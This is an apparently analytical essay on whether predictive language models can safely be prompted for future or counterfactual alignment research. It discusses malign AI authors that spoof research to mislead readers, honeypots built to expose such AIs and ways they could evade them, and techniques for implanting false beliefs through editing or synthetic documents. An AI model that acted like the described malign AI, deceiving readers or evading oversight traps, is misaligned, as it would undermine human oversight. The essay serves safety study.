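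Jermyn's example of airplanes in a world without an industrial revolution shows how training data might pull an altered history back towards what really happened. Similarly, a model given the Patient Research prompt might have a famous chatbot appear in 2022, two decades after the world locked up its computer chips. Such a prediction is worse than an ordinary mistake, because the model then describes a narrow and very unlikely set of worlds in which almost anything might follow. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* counts a model's strong tendency to stay close to the world of its training data as an advantage because it favours ordinary outcomes, but that tendency is an obstacle for someone who needs predictions about a very different world.

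Mistakes of this kind would also be hard to notice. People can eventually compare a prediction of next year's Alignment Forum with the real one, but no record exists of a world that banned machine learning in 2000. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this would help a deceptive model that only pretended to predict. They suggest checking whether the predicted history changes in ways consistent with what we know about our own, though they admit such checks are imprecise.

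They also propose testing how models handle altered facts in a field where people can work out the right answer. For example, one could change the number of dimensions of space to seven in a passage from an electromagnetism textbook and let the model continue. The continuation might give the correct physics for seven dimensions. It might also treat the seven as a misprint and return to the original textbook, or treat the passage as science fiction.

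## The case that either kind of request gains little

Requests about the future and about an altered history both depend on the model describing a world where people do good research and no malign AI interferes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close* (2022) that a predictor can help only a little with solving alignment. It might somewhat improve people's chance of success if that chance was already fair, but it would probably not save them if they had almost none.

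Wentworth likes the basic idea of training a model to imitate alignment researchers, and calls it easily the best of the "dumb" ones. The training is simple, and the result should be about as trustworthy as the researchers. It should do no worse than they would have done, and it could work faster. Ideally, one would simulate the researchers' minds directly and let them work for a long time in a stable place. But people usually plan to prompt a language model for, say, a Wentworth post from 2050. The post's author would live in whatever 2050 the model predicts, rather than in the simulated researchers' world, where no AI is going to take over.

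### Too little and too much generalisation

A model generalises when it does well on inputs unlike its training data. A post from 2050 is useful only if it contains ideas that nobody has had yet, so the model has to generalise far beyond existing text. Wentworth allows that he might spend the coming decades repeating himself, in which case his posts would be easy to predict but nobody would need the predictions.

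If an AI is going to take over before 2050, a model that generalises very well will predict this, and will then predict what that AI would write under Wentworth's name, presumably to help it take over. So the model has to generalise well enough to predict new research but not so well that it predicts the takeover. Wentworth says we don't know how wide this range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

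The range of capability in which a model is useful but does not yet imitate malign AIs may be narrow, because a model can write dangerous text without being superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human alignment researcher trying to write exactly what a malign AI would write if it were far more capable than any human. They think hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival, and trusting even one would be very unwise. To begin imitating malign AIs, a model only needs to understand that they could exist and might try to do dangerous things. This seems much easier than predicting decades of research, so the imitation might begin before the model can produce any useful research. The first imitations would presumably be crude, though, and easier to catch.

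A commenter objected that nobody could be as certain of disaster as Wentworth's argument seemed to require. Wentworth replied that the argument depends on the model's certainty, not ours. A model that can predict research from decades ahead probably also assigns an AI takeover a probability close to 0 or 1. If so, nearly all of its answers are safe or nearly none are, whatever probability we assign to a takeover.

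### Measuring the shortfall in bits

Wentworth measures how much help humanity needs in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so each further bit halves what remains. If a good outcome has probability p, then selecting it takes

bits needed = log₂(1/p)

Wentworth imagines a future model, GPT-12, that gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI. Humanity then needs 5 bits, since 2⁵ is 32. A chance of one in a million requires about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million.

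In Lucassen and Hubinger's toy forecast, people had an 8% chance of solving alignment in time, so they needed about 3.6 bits. A five-year lead tripled the chance to 24%, a gain of 1.6 bits. A gain of that size is very valuable to people who need five bits, but people with a one-in-a-million chance would still have almost no hope after tripling it.

Wentworth gives several arguments that a predictor can supply only a small number of bits, but he doesn't calculate how many. He also expects new problems to appear even if people solve the ones he lists, because optimisation generally becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't enough to determine whether the limit is two bits or ten.

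### What stops the takeover

Someone might try to avoid the AI author by making the model assume that AI never takes over. Wentworth doubts that a prompt can do this and thinks it would require modifying the model's internals. Even if that worked, the model would still have to infer why no takeover happened, and it would favour the most probable reasons.

If the chance of avoiding takeover is one in a million, the reasons it is avoided are mostly very strange. Humanity might destroy itself in a nuclear war, an asteroid might hit the Earth, or aliens might intervene before our AI threatens the rest of the galaxy. Suppose that 1,000 out of a billion futures sampled from the model have no takeover, and that war prevents it in 700 of these, an asteroid in 250, something stranger in 45, and calm, successful research in 5. Then only one answer in 200 would come from a future with the successful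 research that people wanted to ask about.

Many of the other worlds would be useless but not dangerous. Asking for a research post would automatically exclude worlds where nobody is left to write one, such as those where an asteroid has killed everyone. Even some of the disasters might yield useful work, since Hubinger and colleagues were willing to ask about a world where enough alignment researchers survive a nuclear war.

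That proposal also makes the figure of one in a million hard to believe. If a war that stops AI has even a 1 in 100 chance, people have at least that chance of avoiding a takeover and need fewer than seven bits. But the problem can arise with far fewer than twenty bits. If war has a 2 in 100 chance of stopping AI and calm research has a 1 in 100 chance, two thirds of the worlds without a takeover are worlds at war. The problem depends on how rare calm research is compared with everything else that could stop AI.

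Wentworth concludes that people would have to specify the world they want in considerable detail. Jermyn's Patient Research prompt does this, but doing so makes a malign AI a more likely explanation.

### Safe only if already safe

Hubinger and colleagues have a similar worry. If malign AIs are unlikely to exist in the future, asking about the future is probably safe, but people need little help. If malign AIs are likely to exist, people need help badly, but asking is very dangerous. In their words, "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". They think conditioning does nothing to reduce the overall risk of an AI catastrophe unless someone finds a way around this problem.

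This conclusion seems too strong for short horizons. If an AI is going to take over in ten years, a text from two years ahead can still be entirely human, and it could help people who are heading for disaster. The worry applies fully only to dates when malign AIs are already writing. Wentworth also thinks near dates are much safer than distant ones.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the model's predictions would shape the future it predicts. If reading them doubles the chance of success, then an estimate of 10% would make the true chance 20%, an estimate of 20% would make it 40%, and so on. The commenter concluded that only a prediction of certain success would be consistent with its own effects, but a prediction of certain failure would be too, since twice zero is zero, so this gives little reason for optimism. Wentworth said he had deliberately left out such feedback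 loops because they complicate many different plans in different ways.

### Unlikely weather

One commenter argued that Wentworth had confused how unlikely a world is with how much work the model has to do. Suppose a prompt says that it rained on 14 August, was sunny on the 15th, rained on the 16th, and so on. Any long enough sequence is very improbable, but the model can easily continue from it because each day's weather is ordinary. The commenter then suggested choosing weather that affects turnout in important voting districts, so that voters elect politicians who favour very strict regulation of AI. This could make a malign AI less likely without asking the model to do anything difficult.

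This is a good objection to one part of Wentworth's argument. He called the number of bits a direct measure of how far the model must generalise, but the weather example shows that a condition can use up many bits while requiring hardly any generalisation. Another commenter thought he meant only how much people need to change the world, but the objector pointed to a sentence in which Wentworth clearly meant the model.

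The weather example does less to remove the fear of malign AI. The objector admits that the model might find the weather suspicious and infer that an AI is controlling it. On this view, the condition helps only if it reduces the probability of a malign AI faster than it makes the whole world unlikely. Another comment illustrates the difficulty with ten coins lying on a table, all heads. Ten tossed coins have a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing this way, but a person could easily have arranged them.

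The chance that a malign AI already exists limits how unlikely a condition can safely be, since such an AI could have staged the observations. This limit assumes that the AI knows which observations people will choose and arranges them. Hubinger and colleagues note that if the AI is less likely to do this, the limit falls, and less likely conditions become safe. For example, if each day has an even chance of rain, a specific thirty-day sequence of wet and dry days has a probability of about one in a billion. If an AI would leave the weather alone, that sequence is equally improbable with or without the AI, so it is not evidence about whether the AI exists.

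But even a small chance of staging can change the answer. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a malign AI existing, and a one in a million chance to such an AI staging exactly these thirty days. If the sequence has a one in a billion chance of occurring naturally, it is about 1,000 times as likely with the AI as without it, so the odds that the AI exists rise from 1 in 1,000 to about even. An AI would have no reason to pick an arbitrary sequence, but it might have a reason to pick weather that decides elections. It would have little reason to help strict regulators, unless it wanted to deceive people who read predictions. It also wouldn't need to control the weather, because the model receives only reports of the weather, which an AI could fake. A condition is useful only if it affects AI, but that also gives an AI more reason to interfere with it.

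### A researcher who starts again each day

Another commenter replies that the model could avoid the distant future altogether by predicting a researcher who wakes up again and again on the same date. She doesn't remember the earlier days but has a written record of all her work from them. A thousand such days would give her almost three years of sequential work, and the model would never have to predict anything beyond the end of the day. In practice, the starting date would move forward with the real calendar.

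This is a form of iterated distillation and amplification, which *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* describes as training an AI to imitate a person who has limited time but can ask the AI for help. After enough rounds, the AI may do better than the person could alone.

The commenter accepts that an AI might take over during the predicted day, but this is much less likely than a takeover at some point before 2050. The risk is smaller still if the model has enough information about the present to rule out a takeover confidently. People could also occasionally give the notes to the real researcher and compare what she does with the prediction, a check that isn't possible for a post from 2050.

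Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about methods that feed a model's output back in as its next input, because each repetition adds more research that seems to have appeared overnight. Eventually, the model will correctly infer that a predictor like itself wrote the research. The situation then stops getting less likely, but it is still dangerous because the model might infer that this predictor was misaligned. Training the model on the results also adds AI-written text to its data, which makes it more likely to predict an AI author. A model with its own goals might even choose its early outputs to make the later ones easier to predict.

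The proposal could partly address this if a real researcher knowingly agreed to read notes written by a model and continue the work for a day, so the model would have no mystery to explain. But one bad day would still affect every later day through the written record, and the researcher might not notice a flaw designed to deceive her. At five pages a day, a year of work would also leave her over 1,800 pages to read each morning, so she would have to rely on summaries.

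### Asking for less

Another commenter suggested using a model to imitate today's best researchers in much larger numbers, rather than asking it about the future or an altered world. Thousands of imitations could suggest ideas quickly and criticise them, then pass the promising ones to humans. This request requires almost nothing improbable, but it suits broad problems better than deep ones.

Hubinger and colleagues similarly consider accepting that it is unsafe to ask a predictor for anything beyond what a human would probably produce. They also advise against asking for more than the model can do. If a model can't solve alignment, prompting it for a full solution won't change that and only makes it more likely to predict an AI author. One could order conditions from likely to unlikely, measure how much the answers improve with each step, and stop when they no longer do. This would be hard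 to apply to alignment research, because a malign AI's subtly flawed answer could look like an improvement.

Proponents aim to have predictive models produce work that a group of highly capable people could do. This would reduce the danger from AI only if such work makes a large difference that ordinary human work could not.

Wentworth expects people to improve their chances mostly by getting closer to solving alignment themselves, though he thinks good tools for understanding a model's internals could supply some extra bits. If a model with human-level intelligence were to arrive next month and nobody could realistically delay its release, he thinks someone should absolutely prompt it for future alignment research. They should start with a date in the near future and read the answers before going further, since these might contain warnings or a better plan. He thinks this is unlikely to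 work, but he has no better immediate plan.

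## Why a prompt reports an event and does not cause it

Someone who asks a model for research from a world where governments paused AI development usually wants everything else to stay the same. A prompt can't ensure this because it only reports the pause. The model will infer a reason for the pause, and that reason may change the research.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, distinguished learning that something happened from making it happen. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels in his theory. Association concerns what we can conclude from seeing an event, and intervention concerns what follows if someone brings the event about. A counterfactual, in Pearl's strict sense, concerns how a particular history whose outcome we already know would have gone if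 one thing had been different.

### Seeing a pause and imposing one

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that we observed X. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. Pearl's theory describes each event with an equation whose inputs are the event's causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces the equation for X and leaves the others unchanged.

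Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major AI accident in some period. After an accident, governments agree on a pause half the time. Without one, they do so only 2% of the time. If we learn that a pause took place, Bayes' rule gives

P(accident | pause) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 74%

If someone imposes a pause whether or not there has been an accident, the pause is no longer evidence of one. It also comes too late to have prevented one, so

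P(accident | do(pause)) = 10%

Now suppose the period is over and there was no pause, and we want to know what would have happened if someone had imposed one. We first use the real history to revise the probability of an accident. The lack of a pause is mild evidence that there was no accident, and lowers that probability to 0.05 / 0.932, or about 5%. We then add the pause to that history and work out what follows.

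These differences affect the research the model predicts. Suppose 60% of safety papers written during a pause are about accidents if an accident has just happened, and 10% if it hasn't.

| What we ask | Chance of an earlier accident | Share of papers about accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A pause took place. What did people write? | 74% | 47% |
| Someone imposes a pause. What will people write? | 10% | 15% |
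| No pause took place. What would people have written if someone had imposed one? | 5% | 13% |

People who want to know what today's researchers would have found with more time are asking for the counterfactual, but a prompt announcing a pause gives them the 47%. Those papers could still be valuable, since researchers who have just watched a system fail may understand failures better than today's researchers do. But they would be studying systems we may not have, under governments much more frightened than ours. A world where AI can cause a major accident is also more likely to contain AI that writes papers.

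A model with more information can make this problem worse. In the example from Hubinger and colleagues, the model with more information attributed Evan Hubinger's move to an earthquake. Similarly, a model trained on detailed political information might treat a government as very unlikely to agree to a pause without an accident. If it assigns that a probability of 0.2% instead of 2%, the probability of an accident given a pause rises from 74% to about 97%. The probability of an accident under an imposed pause stays at 10%.

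An earthquake that destroys chip factories avoids the problem, because it is no more likely after an AI accident than before one. Learning of the earthquake and causing it would both leave the chance of an earlier accident at 10%.

### A model that believes its own guesses

A model can make a similar mistake about text it wrote itself. *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

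Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize:

P(prize | opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They also tested it on a simulated slot machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who picked the best arm 60% of the time, but it wasn't told which arm that was. They compared treating the model's past choices as evidence with treating them as interventions, using three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the choices were treated as evidence, the model tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When they were treated as interventions, it tried more arms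 and favoured the best one by the end of every run. These six short runs only illustrate the argument, which rests on the probabilities.

In a conversation, the hidden fact might be what a person knows or intends. Let θ be that fact. Suppose the person writes the words x₁ and x₃, and the model writes x₂ in between. If the model treats all three as the person's words, it computes

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

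where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) shouldn't be there, because the model chose x₂ without knowing θ. Leaving it out gives the right answer.

This isn't a problem when a model writes a whole document by itself. If the opening paragraph mentions an accident, the rest of the document should fit with that accident, because the model is sampling one of the many documents that could follow the prompt. It becomes a problem when someone adds outside information. For example, if a real researcher adds comments to a predicted lab notebook and the model continues it the next day, the model may treat a result it made up as one that somebody measured. Proposals to have a model extend a researcher's notes day after day would have to deal with this.

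Ortega and colleagues find the same error in methods that tell a model that a goal has been reached and then let it choose the actions. Choosing a goal gives no evidence about the hidden facts, but the model infers facts that would make the goal easy to reach. A prompt announcing that people have solved alignment has the same effect, so Treutlein expected a textbook obtained that way to describe a world where the problem was easy.

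Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training. The model makes a choice, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what the right choice would have been. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the expert's choice, but the sequence continues from the model's own choice. The model thereby learns not to treat its own choices as evidence. This method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, and they explain that recordings alone are generally not enough. The method would be very hard to apply to an altered history, since no expert can say what researchers would have written during a pause that never took place.

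Another way to avoid this problem is to include the hidden fact in the prompt. If the prompt states which box holds the prize, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. For a pause, the prompt could explain why governments agreed to it and report that there had been no accident. That should help, but a government hiding an accident would publish the same report. Even if the model treats the report as true, the pause must have had some other cause. If half of all pauses without an accident follow a near miss that officials kept secret, the model will assign a 50% probability to such a near miss.

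### Changing the model's internals

Wentworth wanted to change the model's internals because a prompt only conditions the model's distribution over text, whereas a counterfactual requires a different distribution. He pointed to early successes in editing facts inside GPT models but didn't trust those methods with anything as complicated as a world where AI never takes over.

He seems right about what a prompt does, though the text that follows one can still discuss a counterfactual. Suppose a prompt is the opening of a historian's essay on what would have happened if governments had drawn lots and paused AI as a result. A good predictor would continue with the historian's reasoning, which would keep the pause separate from its usual causes. But the essay would contain only the historian's guess about how that world would have turned out, not the research that people there would have spent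 years doing.

Editing a model means finding the numbers that store a fact and overwriting them. Ravfogel and colleagues tested how precise such edits are by asking what a given sentence would have been if the edited model had written it. A language model gives every possible next token a score. One way to pick a token at random is to add separate random noise to each score and take the highest total:

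next token = the token w with the largest score(w) + noise(w)

A language model can choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Fixing the noise removes all randomness, so the same noise can be reused with an edited model. Given a sentence from the original model, the method draws noise that could have produced it and then runs the edited model with that noise. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because it keeps everything about the original event except the edit. The answer depends on how tokens are sampled, since other sampling methods can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactual sentences.

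In one test, experimenters edited GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They used 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. The edited model's versions named Rome 54.6% of the time and still named Paris 45.4% of the time. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. The edit also affected sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre. When the experimenters had the original model continue 500 openings from Wikipedia, the edited model's versions differed by roughly 10 to 15%, even though this editing method was one of the most precise they tried.

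An intervention that moves the Louvre to Rome should leave the rest of its history unchanged wherever the move doesn't affect it. The edited model instead gave the museum a founder typical of Rome, the pope. An edit that added a pause might likewise add events that usually accompany pauses. This model was old and fairly weak, but *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports poor results from a more recent editing method on a much larger model. The method could often implant one aspect of a fact but failed to create a coherent belief.

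### Training a model to believe in the event

People can also make a model predict as if an event were real by changing its training data. They could remove every text that contradicts a pause, train the model on new texts that assume the pause, or do both.

Removing text about an event is hard because the event also leaves traces in documents that never mention it. One reader of a 2025 post on implanting beliefs considered a false baking tip, that cooks should put frozen butter in cake batter. Hiding the truth thoroughly would also require rewriting texts about how cooks shop. The reader thought the amount of rewriting needed depends on how capable the model is. A pause in 2020 would conflict with nearly everything people have since written about AI products, chip sales and programmers' jobs.

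Adding text has worked better than one might expect. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), the post about the baking tips, describes a method developed largely at the AI company Anthropic. The method begins with a detailed description of a world where a false claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news stories or textbooks, then drafts many of each and revises them. The researchers then train a second model on the documents as if they were ordinary web text. They used 40,000 documents for each claim, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

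After training, the models treated a wide range of false claims as true, for example that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway, when the real one was the $500 billion Stargate. It was harder to train them to accept the most absurd claims. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve a physics problem, but when given descriptions of both laws and asked which was true, it chose the real inverse-square law. Wang and colleagues initially reported that revising the documents helped a lot, but they later found a bug in their first drafts and said the benefit was more modest.

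Slocum and colleagues then studied how deeply models hold such beliefs. They compared training on documents, model editing and prompting, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another model write 20 highly persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best. They tested whether the models used a claim in related tasks and estimates, defended it under questioning, and represented it internally like a true statement.

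Prompted models wrote code and made estimates as though the claims were true. But they often abandoned the claims when another model argued with them for four turns, or when instructed to answer by common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents mostly kept treating the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues tested one model with up to 1,200 tokens of thinking, and longer reasoning didn't change this much. People usually describe an altered world in a prompt. A model that answers as though a pause happened may still have the information that there was none, and may return to it when the two conflict.

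Slocum and colleagues tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is processing a true or false statement. In their strictest test, on a smaller Llama model, they searched for any single direction in that activity that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The result depended on how plausible the implanted claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe tell it from real knowledge? |
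|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| Recent event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, in three cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

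The results for claims about events after the cutoff, which nothing in the training data contradicts, support Jermyn's preference for conditions about the future. The comparison somewhat overstates that support, because the researchers reversed surprising real events, so the models already found many of the false versions plausible. A pause in 2020 would be a recent event before the cutoff, but it would contradict far more text than a golfer's choice of league does.

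Even if a probe can spot a false claim, the model may not disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe also responded to features linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted claims a little like thought experiments. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post that replicates some of the earlier results, cautions that language models have various tendencies to behave as if they believed something, rather than crisp beliefs that anyone can easily check. These tendencies can conflict, as they did over gravity.

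Training a new model for every imagined world would be slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that treats as true whatever someone writes between two special markers in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims and had language models write documents that assumed each one was true. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on these documents, with each document placed after its matching claim. To test the model, they put new claims between the markers and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original model did this 9% of the time on simple questions. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000.

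This comes closer than anything else here to a prompt that sets a fact. But the beliefs held up less well under pressure than those from separate training on each claim, and the model often retracted them when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted them. Events after the cutoff were a weak point this time, because the model knew nothing about them from elsewhere and tended to cite the prompt as its source. Further training that penalized the model for mentioning its source raised the rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have taught the model to hide the source without believing the claim any more deeply. They tested only fairly small models and expect that more capable ones may be harder to convince.

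All of these experiments implant fairly narrow claims, and Slocum and colleagues note that many uses would need larger, connected systems of belief. Modeling a world with a pause is one such use. Their tests also weren't designed to show whether a model treats an implanted event as one it observed or one that somebody imposed. Thousands of documents about a pause are still evidence of a pause, so a model trained on them could infer that an accident caused it, just as a prompted model would. The documents can supply a harmless cause, and after enough training the model might accept it, but then somebody has to choose that cause and make everything else consistent with it.

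*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examined how far an implanted belief spreads. For example, training a model on reports of a new planet might make it more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks. A model with 3 billion parameters changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always change the related ones much. To work as an intervention, an implanted belief in a pause would have to change the model's beliefs about later chip sales and research budgets without changing those about earlier accidents.

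## How a predictor explains an unlikely request

A prompt that reports a pause leads a model to infer what caused the pause. Similarly, a prompt that presents a remarkable piece of writing leads the model to infer who wrote it. If a human is unlikely to have written the text, other possible authors become more likely, including some dangerous ones.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for such a game was exceptional human players. By 2022, it was almost certainly a computer. The explanation changed because computers had become far more likely to play at that level, not because people had become worse at chess.

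Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that in both years one recorded game in ten is between computers, and that human players produce a game this strong once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose also that computers produced one in every million games in 1990 and in every second game in 2022. By Bayes' rule, the odds that computers played the game are

1990: 1/9 × (1/1,000,000) / (1/10,000) = 1 to 900

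2022: 1/9 × (1/2) / (1/10,000) ≈ 556 to 1

A clumsy game from 2022 would still point to human players, since modern chess programs rarely play badly.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in writing. As AI systems publish more, any given text is more likely to have been written by an AI, and as they improve, this becomes especially true of good texts. Prompts that ask a model to reason step by step work partly by making a good reasoner the more likely author. Once AIs reason better than people, such a prompt also makes an AI author more likely, unless something else in the prompt suggests a human author.

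### A solution to alignment next year

Suppose someone prompts a model with a paper that appears next year and claims to solve alignment completely. Researchers may really have solved it, or they may have made a mistake. A malign AI may have written the paper to mislead its readers. The model might even infer that its training data come from a simulation whose operators placed the paper there. (Fiction, forgery and a prompt written to test the model are also possible.)

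Alice, Jermyn's imagined researcher, could be an expert, someone merely overconfident, or a deceptive AI. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* added that a company might announce a solution because everyone involved was honestly mistaken, perhaps misled by an early deceptive AI. Jermyn fully agreed.

Adding endorsements is the natural way to rule out mistakes, but it does nothing to rule out a malign AI. Suppose that next year someone has a 1 in 2 chance of publishing a paper with a mistaken solution and a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing one with a correct solution. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign AI exists, in which case it would certainly publish such a paper, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a simulation whose operators would place such a paper in it. Now add a report that ten leading researchers checked the paper and found it correct. Suppose they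 would approve a mistaken paper only once in 10,000 times. They would approve a correct one, and an AI or the operators of a simulation could arrange their approval.

| Explanation | A paper claims a full solution | Ten leading researchers also confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct human work | 0.002% | 6% |
| Honest mistake | 99.98% | 31% |
| Malign AI | 0.02% | 62% |
| Simulation | 0.0002% | 0.6% |

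The endorsements make correct human work about 3,000 times as likely, which is why someone would add them. But they make the malign AI more likely by the same factor, so it remains ten times as likely as correct human work. More endorsements would remove the remaining mistakes without changing that ratio.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the malign AI to seem far-fetched. They reply that a full solution within a year by the normal route is also very improbable, and a good predictor has to weigh how likely each explanation is relative to the other.

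### Deriving the floor

Spoofing means producing observations that make a false picture of the world look true. Let p be the probability the model gives to a malign AI already existing that could spoof anything. Let h be the chance that the requested text would appear if there were no such AI, and let s be the chance that it would appear if there were one. Then

P(AI | text) / P(no AI | text) = p / (1 − p) × s / h

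*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that the AI knows what people will ask for and always supplies it, so s is 1. A text that humans would produce with probability h then multiplies the odds of a malign AI by 1/h. If p is 1 in 10,000 and h is 1 in 100, the odds rise from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If h is one in a million, they rise to about 100 to 1 in favour of a malign AI.

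The two explanations are equally likely when h equals p × s / (1 − p), which is nearly p × s when p is small. If the AI would certainly produce the text, the threshold for h is about 1 in 10,000. If the AI would produce it only 1 time in 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10 million, so people can ask for much less likely things.

| Chance that the text appears without a malign AI | Probability of a malign AI if it would certainly produce the text | Probability if it would do so 1 time in 1,000 |
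|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

The formula also implies the floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe. If s is 1, then s / h can't be less than 1, so no observation can make an existing malign AI less likely, and the risk never falls below p. For example, conditioning on an earthquake that destroys every chip factory would make it harder for anyone to build a malign AI afterwards, but one that already existed could have faked the news of the earthquake.

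Lucassen and Hubinger calculate that a request is too unlikely to be worth making, even if an honest answer would guarantee success, when h is below the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding without the request. In their toy forecast, people had an 8% chance of solving alignment in time, or odds of about 0.087. With p at 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 1 in 115,000. At that limit, the answer has only an 8% chance of coming from a world without a malign AI, so people would do equally well by not asking. The post advises staying far above the limit, since going near it would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

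### Why an AI would fake the text

Much depends on the assumption that s is 1, which requires an AI in the predicted world to care about readers in ours. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests that such an AI might suspect its world is a prediction. If it were right, anything it published under a human name might reach real people, who might build what it described. Once it controlled its own world, it could produce a thousand years of fake research with little effort.

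Hubinger and colleagues concede that many malign AIs may have no interest in this, but argue that the danger exists as long as some do and the model's predictions take that into account. This is enough to keep s above zero, but not to bring it near 1. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that friendly AIs might also try to reach us this way, and leave open whether this would help much. Their texts might be safe to read, but readers would still have to tell them apart from the others.

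In a comment on the same post, Jermyn points out that s may be well below 1 if the AI doesn't know the request in advance and has to guess it. He suggests writing ten different conditions that would all work and choosing one at random, so that the AI could guess correctly at most one time in ten.

Lucassen replied with a smaller example. Suppose four conditions would each help, and each has a 1 in 8 chance of happening naturally. They must be mutually exclusive, or the AI could bring about all four. If people pick one at random, that condition has a 1 in 8 chance of happening without the AI and a 1 in 4 chance with it, so the odds of a malign AI double. If people instead ask for a world in which any one of the four happens, that has a 1 in 2 chance without the AI and is certain with it. The odds double again, so picking at random is no better than making the less specific request. Jermyn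 accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising.

Another idea is to condition on something that no AI can control. Hubinger and colleagues imagine people committing to ignore a predictor's output if a truly random number generator gives a certain number. Someone could then condition on that number coming up. A malign AI couldn't make it more likely, so s would equal h and the odds would stay the same. This makes spoofing harder, but the model receives only a record of the number, so an AI could still have hacked the generator or tricked people into trusting a false one.

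Changing the training data might also lower s. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all text written by AIs while keeping human text about them. The model might then learn that its camera never records an AI's writing and predict only human authors, even in a world full of AIs. If some AI text gets through the filter, the data no longer support that rule. Even a perfect filter may not be enough, because a malign AI could persuade people to write text on its behalf.

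### Trying to expose a malign author

An honest researcher and a malign AI would both have endorsements, so endorsements can't tell them apart. Jermyn therefore looks for situations in which the two would behave differently. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, he proposes *honeypots*, prompts that describe a world with an opportunity a malign AI would want to take.

In his first version, humanity has promised to hand over its weapons and factories to any AI that passes a test no human can pass. The handover would greatly harm people, so an AI that cared about them would not claim the prize, but a malign one would gain by coming forward. One could prompt the model with this world and an interview with Alice, then ask for other people's observations to see whether she has taken over.

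The offer is so strange that Alice might recognise it as a trap. Jermyn makes it more plausible by having only one country, perhaps one that is losing a war, offer its weapons in return for help destroying its enemy. He then reduces the prompt further, to a statement that there are opportunities that benefit an AI and harm people. He leaves out as much as possible because any detail he invents might look wrong, and the model will fill the gaps with probable ones.

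A honeypot catches an AI only if the AI acts on the opportunity it offers. Jermyn admits that Alice could wait for a particular date, or act only in ways too subtle for people to notice, such as gradually steering human culture over a million years. A commenter warned that people could not safely study such a world closely, because anything they read from it might manipulate them. Honeypots are weakest against the kind of AI that the floor assumes, which anticipates people's requests and can fake whatever they observe.

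### The model's probabilities, not ours

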